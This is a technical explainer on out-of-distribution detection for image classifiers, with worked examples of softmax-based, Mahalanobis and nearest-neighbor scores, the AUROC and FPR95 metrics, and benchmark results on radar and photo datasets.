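# Feature-space and energy-based scores for out-of-distribution detection

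## Scores that flag images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. The problem is most familiar in image classification, where a neural network sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of these classes, even when none of them fits. For example, a network trained on ten types of military vehicle labels a photograph of a cat as one of the ten vehicles, sometimes with a high probability. This design assumes that test images come from the same distribution as the training images, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. Images with the same classes and conditions as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and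 images from classes or conditions that the training data did not cover are out-of-distribution (OOD).

Post-hoc methods compute a single number for each input, an OOD score, from quantities a trained classifier already produces, without retraining it. Other methods change the training itself. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbor distance compare an image's internal representation with those of the training images. The energy score uses the class outputs, and activation-shaping methods edit the internal representation before the network computes those outputs.

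### From pixels to a class name

A plain example comes from *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026). The inputs are pictures of ships from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an imaging radar that forms a detailed picture by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path, and there are three classes. An encoder, which is everything in the network except its last layer, converts the picture into a list of numbers, the features (or embedding). The list has between 384 and 2,048 entries, depending on the encoder. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and gets three raw numbers, the logits, one per class. A function named softmax then turns the logits a₁, a₂, a₃ into probabilities:

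pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃))

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability.

Suppose the logits for three classes are 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Softmax has no output for "none of these". The three probabilities always sum to one, so the largest is never below a third. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. An image that produces weak outputs for every class can therefore still get a probability of 94% for one of them, if that class's logit is far enough above the other two.

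The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

### The baseline score

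Hendrycks and Gimpel set the baseline for the field by showing that softmax probabilities can still help detect unfamiliar images. They found that the probability of the predicted class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The noise images had an average MSP of 91%, but in about 90% of random pairs of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher MSP. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck, photographs of scenes had an average MSP of 72%, and the familiar image had the higher MSP in about 95% of pairs. An MSP of 90% therefore means little until it is compared with the values that the same network gives to images from its own classes.

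To serve as an OOD score, MSP has to be reversed so that larger values mean an image is less like the training data. The radar ship paper uses 1 − MSP, and Salehi and colleagues list the score as −MSP; both put images in the same order. The detector flags an image as OOD if its score exceeds a chosen threshold, and otherwise accepts it and passes on the predicted class. Choosing that threshold from few images is a separate problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the same direction in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, but many other papers use the opposite one. For example, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, accept an image when its score is above the threshold, so large scores mark familiar images. Combining code from two papers therefore requires checking the sign first.

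### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Scores are usually compared by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, so lower is better. Ten invented values of 1 − MSP are enough to compute both.

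| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| OOD | 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one OOD image and one ID image, in which the OOD image scores higher. There are 25 pairs here. The OOD image at 0.15 scores higher than three of the ID images, those at 0.30 and 0.40 score higher than four each, and those at 0.60 and 0.75 score higher than all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84.

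For FPR95, 95% of five images is 4.75, so the threshold has to accept all five ID images. The lowest threshold that does so is 0.45, since the rule flags only scores that exceed it. Three of the five OOD images (0.15, 0.30 and 0.40) fall below it, so FPR95 is 60%. The detector misses most OOD images despite a respectable AUROC because one ID image has an unusually high score of 0.45. Without that image, the threshold drops to 0.20, FPR95 drops to 20%, and AUROC rises to 0.95.

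Real detectors show the same gap between the two numbers. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before taking the MSP. Against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AUROC was 0.90, but a threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 51% of the SVHN images. The same threshold accepted only 4% of images from Tiny ImageNet. A detector in use has one threshold, and nobody knows in advance which kind of OOD image it will receive, so an average over several OOD sets can hide a high error rate on the kind that appears.

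Papers also disagree about which group FPR95 treats as positive. Liang and colleagues call the ID images positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues call the OOD images positive, which makes FPR95 the share of ID images falsely flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, catching all five OOD images takes a threshold just under 0.15. That flags the ID images at 0.20 and 0.45, so the second FPR95 is 40% for the same ten scores. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, give the two quantities separate names and complain that papers cite one another while switching between them without comment. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never mention which definition they use. The choice doesn't affect AUROC because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the groups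 and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

### Kinds of unfamiliar image

Images can differ from the training data in several ways, and a score that handles one may fail on another. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training classes but belong to none of them, while far-OOD images are clearly different. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the conditions change. The radar examples below use MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicle types. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023) tests all three cases on this dataset.

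| Kind of image | Classifier of everyday photographs | Classifier of radar vehicle images |
|---|---|---|
| ID | a new photograph of a dog, a training class | a new image of a known vehicle at almost the same viewing angle |
| Near-OOD | an apple or a bottle | a vehicle type left out of training |
| Far-OOD | a house number | a handwritten digit, or random noise |
| Covariate shift | a blurry dog | a known vehicle seen from 30° above the horizontal after training at 17° |

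*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) formally distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of images P(X) changes, but P(C|X), the probability of each class C given the image X, does not. In semantic shift, P(C|X) changes, as when new classes appear. Real test sets often mix the two. For example, photographs of places differ from an object classifier's training images both in what they show and in how they were collected, so a high AUROC on them does not show which difference the score detected.

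Near-OOD detection ought to be the hard case, and it can be expected to be difficult in radar images because they carry heavy speckle (grainy noise) and different vehicles scatter the signal in similar ways, as Lee and Kim (2024) note in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*. They trained a network on five MSTAR vehicles and used the other five as unknowns, and MSP separated the groups fairly well. When they swapped the groups, the boundary became much less clear, even though the sensor, the ten vehicles and the score were the same. The evidence is a pair of scatter plots, which don't give the size of the effect, but it is enough to distrust any result that rests on one choice of held-out classes.

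Far-OOD detection is not reliably easy either. Inkawhich trained a small classifier on seven MSTAR vehicles, with 25 images of each, on top of an encoder trained mostly on ship images, and scored inputs with a version of MSP. AUROC was 0.82 against the three held-out vehicle types, but 0.22 against handwritten digits and 0.21 against random noise. The last two values are far below chance, so the network usually gave digits and noise a *higher* predicted probability than real vehicles. Adding unrelated radar images to the training set, and training the network to spread probability evenly over the classes for them, raised these two values to 0.96 and nearly 1, but this changes the training and so is not a post-hoc fix. It seems safest to use "near" and "far" to describe content and to measure difficulty separately. Benchmarks do not always make this distinction. Zhang and colleagues group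 their OOD sets by content for CIFAR-10, but by measured difficulty for ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes leave no clear line between similar and dissimilar.

Unlike the other two, covariate shift raises the question of whether the detector should flag it at all. Zhang and colleagues say it should not, because a blurry dog is still a dog. In their "full-spectrum" tests, such images count as ID, and flagging one is an error. MSP often makes this error. On ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.61 when corrupted, restyled and re-collected images are added to the ID set. Counting these images as ID is reasonable if the classifier still recognizes the dog, but many classifiers do not, and accuracy in the same tests fell from 76% to 54%.

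The loss can be much steeper in radar. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on 40 civilian vehicle types and varied the depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away and 26% when it was 45° away. In another experiment, the training set included images of 30 types at both 15° and 60°, but images of the other ten only at 15°. At 60°, the network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and assigned about 90% of their images to one of the other 30 types. These are known classes, so the full-spectrum rule would have the detector accept them, and the operator would receive mostly wrong names. Flagging a large change of angle therefore seems more helpful than mistaken for a radar classifier. Since the collection angle is normally recorded, Shaya suggests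 comparing it directly with the angles in the training set, which needs no OOD score.

Conditions also include the ground around the object. Shaya blanked out the center of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network on the thin frame of clutter that remained. The network still classified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on full images can use the same cue, so a score built on its features may respond as much to unfamiliar ground as to an unfamiliar vehicle.

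### How much data stands behind a benchmark

Most of what researchers know about these scores comes from two photo datasets, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-10. MSTAR differs from both because it consists of radar images.

| Data set | Classes | Training images | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 1.2 million | about 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| MSTAR (one common split) | 10 | 3,671 | about 370 |

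CIFAR-10 has about four times as many training images per class as ImageNet-1K, although it is often called a small benchmark because it has few classes and tiny pictures. Good results on CIFAR-10 in its usual form show that a score works with ten classes, but not whether it works with only a few hundred training images per class.

Even the MSTAR figure needs care, because two papers that report "MSTAR" results may have trained on sets that differ in size by a quarter. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) treats the split in the table as standard, with training images at a depression angle of 17° and 3,203 test images at 15°. *SAVERS* (2018) uses a different split, with 2,747 training images, also at 17°. For a split of that size, *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) lists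 between 232 and 299 images per vehicle.

The images are also not independent of one another. The radar recorded each vehicle at almost every degree of a full circle, and Shaya warns that neighboring views are near-duplicates, so a random split would put nearly identical images on both sides. A few hundred images of one vehicle vary less than a few hundred photographs of different dogs. The number of images is also small relative to the number of features. Inkawhich's encoder, a ResNet-18, outputs 512 numbers per image, and a typical MSTAR class has fewer than 512 training images.

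## Fitting a Mahalanobis distance

MSP ignores the overall level of the logits. Feature-space scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The simplest is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. But training features vary much more in some directions than in others, and a deviation of a given size is more unusual in a direction where they vary little. The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the spread of the training features in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned it into an OOD score for already trained classifiers.

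### From softmax to a distance

The derivation starts from a model of the features. Suppose that the features z of images in class j follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μⱼ. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies around the class mean and how the features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from z to class j is

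dⱼ(z) = (z − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

and the probability density of class j at z is proportional to exp(−dⱼ(z)/2). Multiplying out the distance gives three terms:

dⱼ(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μⱼᵀS⁻¹z + μⱼᵀS⁻¹μⱼ

Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, just as a constant subtracted from every logit does. What remains is a softmax over the logits

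aⱼ = μⱼᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μⱼᵀS⁻¹μⱼ + log βⱼ

where βⱼ is the share of images that belong to class j. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what the last layer of a network computes. Lee and colleagues concluded that the features of a trained classifier "might" follow such Gaussians. The argument only runs one way, though. Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but a network can end in a softmax without having Gaussian features.

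The algebra is still useful because it shows that softmax cancels the term zᵀS⁻¹z, which the Mahalanobis distance keeps. This term grows with the size of the features.

As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the smallest distance. This was about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100 (small photographs like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes). The class means and the shared covariance therefore describe the classes well enough to tell them apart, but this doesn't show that each class is Gaussian.

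### The fitting steps

Fitting takes one pass through the training images and no OOD data:

1. Run every training image through the network and store its features zᵢ and its label.
2. Average the features of each class to get μⱼ.
3. Subtract from each zᵢ the mean of its own class, multiply the resulting vector by its own transpose, and average these matrices over all N training images: S = (1/N) × the sum of (zᵢ − μⱼ)(zᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ.
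4. Invert S.
5. For a new image, compute dⱼ(z) for every class. The smallest value is the OOD score.

Lee and colleagues use the opposite sign.

Sharing the covariance across classes means that each class needs fewer images. With 512 features, S has 131,328 distinct entries, and step 3 estimates them from all the training images together instead of from one class at a time. If there are still too few images, S has no inverse. A common fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) adds 0.00001 after scaling the features to length one.

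Suppose a class has two features, with mean (0, 0) and a covariance matrix S that has 4 and 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The features then have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the squared distance of a point (x, y) from the mean is x²/4 + y²/0.25.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.25/0.25 = 9 |

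The order reverses because the second point, though only half as far from the mean, is three standard deviations out, while the first is one and a half. If we add a second class with mean (4, 0), the first point's squared distance from it is 1/4 = 0.25, which becomes that point's score. The second point's squared distance from the new class is 16/4 + 9 = 13, so its score stays at 9.

If the features were Gaussian, a formula would give the threshold. With two features, for example, 95% of a class would lie within a squared distance of 5.99 from the class mean. Real features are seldom close enough to Gaussian for this to work. For any distribution, however, the average squared distance of the training images from their own class means equals the number of features, so a score of 500 is unremarkable for a network with 512 features.

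### Layer weights, input perturbation and the OOD data they need

The method that made Lee and colleagues' headline results has two further parts. The first uses several layers. They computed class means, a covariance and a distance at the end of each block of the network, after averaging each feature map to a single number, and added up the distances with a weight for each layer. The second part perturbs the image before scoring it. It shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class:

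x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ dⱼ(x))

As in ODIN, this is meant to help familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues measured what each part adds for a ResNet (a widely used convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.90 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.97 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 0.94 | 45% |
| with input perturbation | 0.98 | 8% |
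| with layer weights | 0.98 | 9% |
| with both | 0.99 | 4% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance detects OOD inputs better than MSP but worse than ODIN. Most of the improvement comes from input perturbation and layer combination, which both need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose the perturbation size ε from 11 values and fitted the layer weights by logistic regression, using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images. These OOD images came from the same set as the test images, so the detector was tuned on the same kind of OOD data it was tested on.

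They also tried tuning on adversarial images instead of OOD ones. Adversarial images are ID images with small changes that push the classifier toward a wrong answer. This sometimes worked almost as well, but for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on SVHN rose from 8% to 58%, compared with 80% for MSP.

Tuning on the wrong OOD set can be worse. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the full method on SVHN and tested it on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a set of scene photographs. With the same kind of CIFAR-100 network, AUROC was 0.58 on Tiny ImageNet and 0.43 on LSUN, compared with 0.98 on both when the method was tuned on the matching set. A detector with near-perfect published results can therefore do worse than chance on an OOD set its designers did not anticipate.

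For this reason *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left out the layer weighting, and most later work uses only the last layer's features, so the score has no settings to tune. Some methods still use earlier layers, which matter in some medical networks. *MM++* (2026), for example, joins features from the last layer and several earlier ones into one vector and computes a single distance on it.

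### Whether the features have to be Gaussian

Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to know why the score worked even though they thought the shared covariance was implausible. The last layer multiplies features by class weights, so the features of each class tend to stretch outward from the origin in their own direction. Clusters that stretch in different directions have different covariances.

Their method was to split the distance into separate directions. The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions that can be ranked by how much the training features vary along them. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i and yᵢ is how far the image deviates in that direction, then

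d(z) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … 

A direction with little variance has a small λᵢ, so even a slight deviation along it adds a lot to the distance.

In one experiment, a ResNet with 512 features was trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier that used only the nine feature-space directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503 directions, its accuracy was 20.5%. For detecting SVHN images, however, the Mahalanobis distance along those 503 directions had an AUROC of 0.94, equal to that of the full distance, while the distance along the top nine had 0.88. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, without class labels, also had an AUROC of 0.94, with or without the top nine directions.

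On this pair of data sets, the score works even without the classes, so its success doesn't depend on their being Gaussian. It detects house numbers because they produce small deviations in directions where CIFAR-10 images hardly vary and which the classifier hardly uses. The derivation from softmax may have suggested the score, but it doesn't explain why the score works here.

However, house numbers are far-OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, and the result does not carry over to near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tested the version without labels on a CIFAR-100 network, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set. Its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, compared with 0.75 for the distance to the nearest class, so the class means do matter when OOD images resemble the training images.

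### Subtracting a background distance

An AUROC of 0.75 is still poor, and MSP reached 0.80 on the same images. To find the cause, Ren and colleagues examined each direction separately and found nearly the reverse of Kamoi and Kobayashi's pattern. The CIFAR-10 images deviated more than the ID images along the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups looked the same along all the others. Those other directions still contributed to every distance and obscured the difference along the top 120.

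Ren and colleagues simulated points with 1,024 features, of which only the first differs between classes. That feature is centered at −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and at −3 and +3 for the OOD points. Along the first feature, the OOD points are eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to their squared distance. The remaining 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every point, but this amount varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 45. Although the first feature alone would clearly separate the OOD points, its contribution is comparable to this noise, and AUROC is only 0.83.

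Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

rⱼ(z) = dⱼ(z) − d₀(z)

Here d₀ is the distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training images without their labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance S₀. The score is the smallest rⱼ over the classes. It ranks images in the same order as the ratio of the features' likelihood under the best-fitting class Gaussian to their likelihood under the Gaussian for all the training data. A feature that does not differ between classes has nearly the same mean and variance in both fits, so its contribution cancels. In the simulation, the score averages about 0 for ID points and about 56 for OOD points, and AUROC is 1.

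On real data, the gains are smaller and depend on how the network was trained. The genomics test uses DNA sequences from 10 types of bacteria as ID data and sequences from 60 other types as OOD data.

| ID and OOD data | Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | trained from scratch | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | trained from scratch | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
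| Genomics | trained from scratch | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | pre-trained on other images | n/a | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | the same, then fine-tuned | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The relative distance helps most when the network has never been trained on the ID classes and its features describe many things unrelated to them. After fine-tuning, the plain distance is slightly better. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative features, which leaves little to subtract. In the genomics test, fine-tuning did not have this effect, and the plain distance's AUROC stayed at 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the relative distance.

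The genomics network also shows that detection can get worse as classification improves. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with the accuracy and then leveled off.

Subtracting the background distance cancels the contribution of directions that carry no class information, but in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment these were the directions that distinguished the house-number images from the in-distribution data. The relative distance should therefore help with near-OOD images and have little effect or do some harm with far-OOD ones.

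### Features of unequal length

The plain distance can work on one network and fail on another that classifies about as well, and relative distance does not explain why. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and a ViT-B classified 84.5%. On NINCO, an OOD set whose makers removed ImageNet classes, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 58% with SwinV2-B and 31% with the ViT-B.

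The difference lies in the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. If the features of a class are Gaussian, their squared length averages tr(S) + ‖μⱼ‖², where tr(S) is the sum of the variances. In high dimensions, nearly all vectors have a squared length close to that average. Vectors of 1,024 independent standard normal numbers have a length of about 32, give or take 0.7. SwinV2-B also has 1,024 features, but the lengths of its feature vectors vary widely both between and within classes, with many extreme values. The lengths of ViT-B's feature vectors vary about as little as the Gaussian model predicts.

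Unequal feature lengths also make the shared covariance fit less well, since classes with longer features tend to spread more. Müller and Hein measured how much the variance of each class differs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions. The result was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT-B, where 0 is a perfect match.

The score therefore depends partly on the length of the feature vector, and images with short vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not. To test this, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the NINCO images by a constant and left the ID images unchanged. Doubling the features brought FPR95 to zero. Halving them, or setting them all to zero, made the detector accept every OOD image. Training images in this network have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their class means, so the detector accepts a vector of zeros if any of the 1,000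 class means lies within roughly that squared distance of the origin.

Images that contain almost nothing, such as a solid black square, tend to produce short feature vectors. This explains why the score can accept them as in-distribution. Müller and Hein ran 17 sets of synthetic images, including noise and single colors, through three networks and counted a set as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of it. The plain distance failed on 5 of the 17 sets with one network, 10 with another and 14 with the third.

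Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

The means, the covariance and the distances are then all computed from the normalized features ẑ. The vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only a vector's direction affects the distance. With normalization, none of the 17 synthetic sets failed on any of the three networks. For SwinV2-B, the mismatch between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%.

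Müller and Hein then tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet, each with five OOD sets.

| Score | Mean FPR95 | Networks improved by unit length |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 41 of 44 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 39 of 44 |

Mahalanobis++ was the best score tested on 30 of the 44 networks. Its mean gain was 7.6 points, partly because of one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without that network, the mean gain is still 6.6 points. Compared with the plain distance, the relative distance lowered the average FPR95 on the two near-OOD sets from 62.5% to 58.8%. As expected, the overall averages imply that it slightly raised FPR95 on the three far-OOD sets, from about 29% to 30%.

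Two of the three exceptions are ViTs trained with augreg, a recipe that combines image augmentation and regularization. One of these is the ViT-B from the comparison above. Their feature lengths were already well behaved, so scaling only removed information, and FPR95 rose by about 3 points. Another ViT-B started from the same pre-trained weights but was fine-tuned differently. It was slightly more accurate, but its FPR95 with the plain distance was 54%, compared with 26% for the first ViT-B. Scaling its features to unit length lowered this to 38%.

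The third exception is an ordinary ResNet-50, which matters because networks of this family are often used with small sensor data sets. Scaling its features to unit length lowered its FPR95 on near-OOD images from 76% to 65%, but raised it on far-OOD images from 32% to 43%. A ResNet-101 showed the same pattern. In these networks, the length of the features probably helps to detect images that are plainly different. Combining unit length with the relative distance was worse still, and raised the overall FPR95 of the three standard ResNets by 8 to 13 points. On CIFAR-100, the FPR95 of a ResNet-18 fell from 79% to 73%, which still leaves most OOD images undetected.

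Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a much smaller benefit. Across 12 transformers, the mean FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain distance and 36.0% with features scaled to unit length, and two ViTs got worse by about 3 points. So the size of the gain depends on the networks tested. Janiak and colleagues replaced the fixed scaling with an adjustable one, z / ‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives unit length. Choosing β for each network using only ID images lowered the mean FPR95 to 35.3%.

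These findings qualify Kamoi and Kobayashi's conclusion. The distance can work without Gaussian features, but a single covariance has to describe every class reasonably well, and it doesn't when feature lengths vary widely. Anyone fitting the score can check for this beforehand by plotting the training images' feature lengths by class, which requires no OOD data. If the lengths hardly vary, there is little reason to expect scaling the features to unit length to help.

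All these versions use only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance of the distances across classes to Mahalanobis++. A familiar image is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an unfamiliar image tends to be fairly far from every mean. This pattern follows from neural collapse, the tendency of features in a well-trained classifier to cluster tightly around evenly spaced class means. The added term improved on the earlier Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These benchmarks have at least ten classes, whereas in a three-class classifier, such as the one for radar ships, the variance would be computed from only three distances.

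## Measuring distance to the nearest training images

All the Mahalanobis scores summarize the training images with class means and a covariance matrix, and they fail when that summary fits badly. A simpler approach keeps the features of every training image and measures how far a new image lies from the closest ones. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) proposed a detector of this kind. Later work usually starts from the version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022).

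### The algorithm

1. Run every training image through the network and divide its feature vector by its length.
2. Store all n of these unit vectors.
3. For a new image, compute the features and scale them to unit length in the same way.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new vector to every stored one, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. The k-th smallest distance, rₖ, is the OOD score. Flag the image if rₖ exceeds a threshold, usually one that accepts 95% of ID images.

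The images used to set the threshold must not be among the stored training images, because a stored image has distance zero from itself. Sun and colleagues use the opposite sign for the score.

For two unit vectors u and v at an angle θ, the distance depends only on the angle:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

The Euclidean distance between two unit-length feature vectors is 0 when they point the same way, about 1.41 when they are at a right angle, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Distance increases as cosine similarity decreases, so sorting training images from nearest to farthest gives the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest cosine similarity.

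The scaling is essential. On one ImageNet network, it lowered FPR95 by 61 points, to 38%. Without it, the detector accepted nearly every OOD image, because the ID images had longer feature vectors than the OOD images, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in similar directions. *Catalyst* (2026) defines the score on unscaled features and averages the k smallest distances instead of taking the k-th. Sun and colleagues found that averaging made little difference, so it is more important to check borrowed code for the scaling.

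### Six stored vectors and two test images

A single angle describes a unit vector with two entries. Suppose six stored training images lie at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30°, 40° and 90°, so five form a cluster and one is alone. Test image A lies at 14°, inside the cluster, and test image B lies at 88°, next to the lone image. The angle between B and the stored vector at 30° is 58°, which has a cosine of 0.530, so the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.530) = 0.97.

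| Stored vector | Distance from A | Distance from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| 10° | 0.07 | 1.26 |
| 20° | 0.10 | 1.12 |
| 30° | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| 40° | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 1.23 | 0.03 |

With k = 1, A scores 0.07 and B scores 0.03, so B looks more familiar because of a single training image. With k = 3, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.97, which reverses the order. The new order is an improvement if the single image near B got into the training set by mistake, but not if it is a rare, correct example of its class. With k = 6, the scores are 1.23 and 1.39, so the difference shrinks to 0.16. The cluster has only five images, so A's sixth neighbor lies outside it.

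### Distance as a measure of density

The method makes no assumption about the shape of a class. Suppose the features of a vehicle photographed from every side form a ring. The class mean then lies in the empty middle, and the Mahalanobis distance is smallest there, although no training image is nearby. The distance to the k-th nearest training image is small only close to the ring. Sun and colleagues ran a standard statistical test on their features and rejected the hypothesis that each class is Gaussian. With thousands of images, however, such a test also rejects the hypothesis because of small deviations that may not matter.

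What the k-th distance measures is how densely the training images surround a point. A ball that just reaches the k-th neighbor contains a share k/n of the training images. Unit vectors with m entries lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the area within a small distance r grows as r to the power m − 1. Dividing the share by the area gives an estimate of the density at z:

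p(z) ≈ k / (c · n · rₖ^(m−1))

Here c is a constant, and k, n and m are the same for every image, so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that if OOD images are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions, a threshold on rₖ is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the image is ID. Near-OOD images don't meet this condition because they cluster near the training classes.

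### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Sun and colleagues tested the score after ordinary classifier training and after supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of images in the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives FPR95, averaged over several OOD sets. In the contrastive rows, the Mahalanobis column shows results for SSD+, which applies Mahalanobis distance to contrastive features.

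| ID data and training | MSP | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 58% | 38% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | n/a | 17% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100, contrastive | n/a | 43% | 37% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 67% | 87% | 55% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | n/a | 63% | 38% |

The k-NN distance has the lowest average in every row, but the results vary widely between OOD sets. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets, including SVHN's house numbers, where its FPR95 was 9% compared with 28% for k-NN. This fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, since the Euclidean distance, which k-NN uses, doesn't magnify deviations in low-variance directions. But on photographs of places, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 84%, compared with 48% for k-NN.

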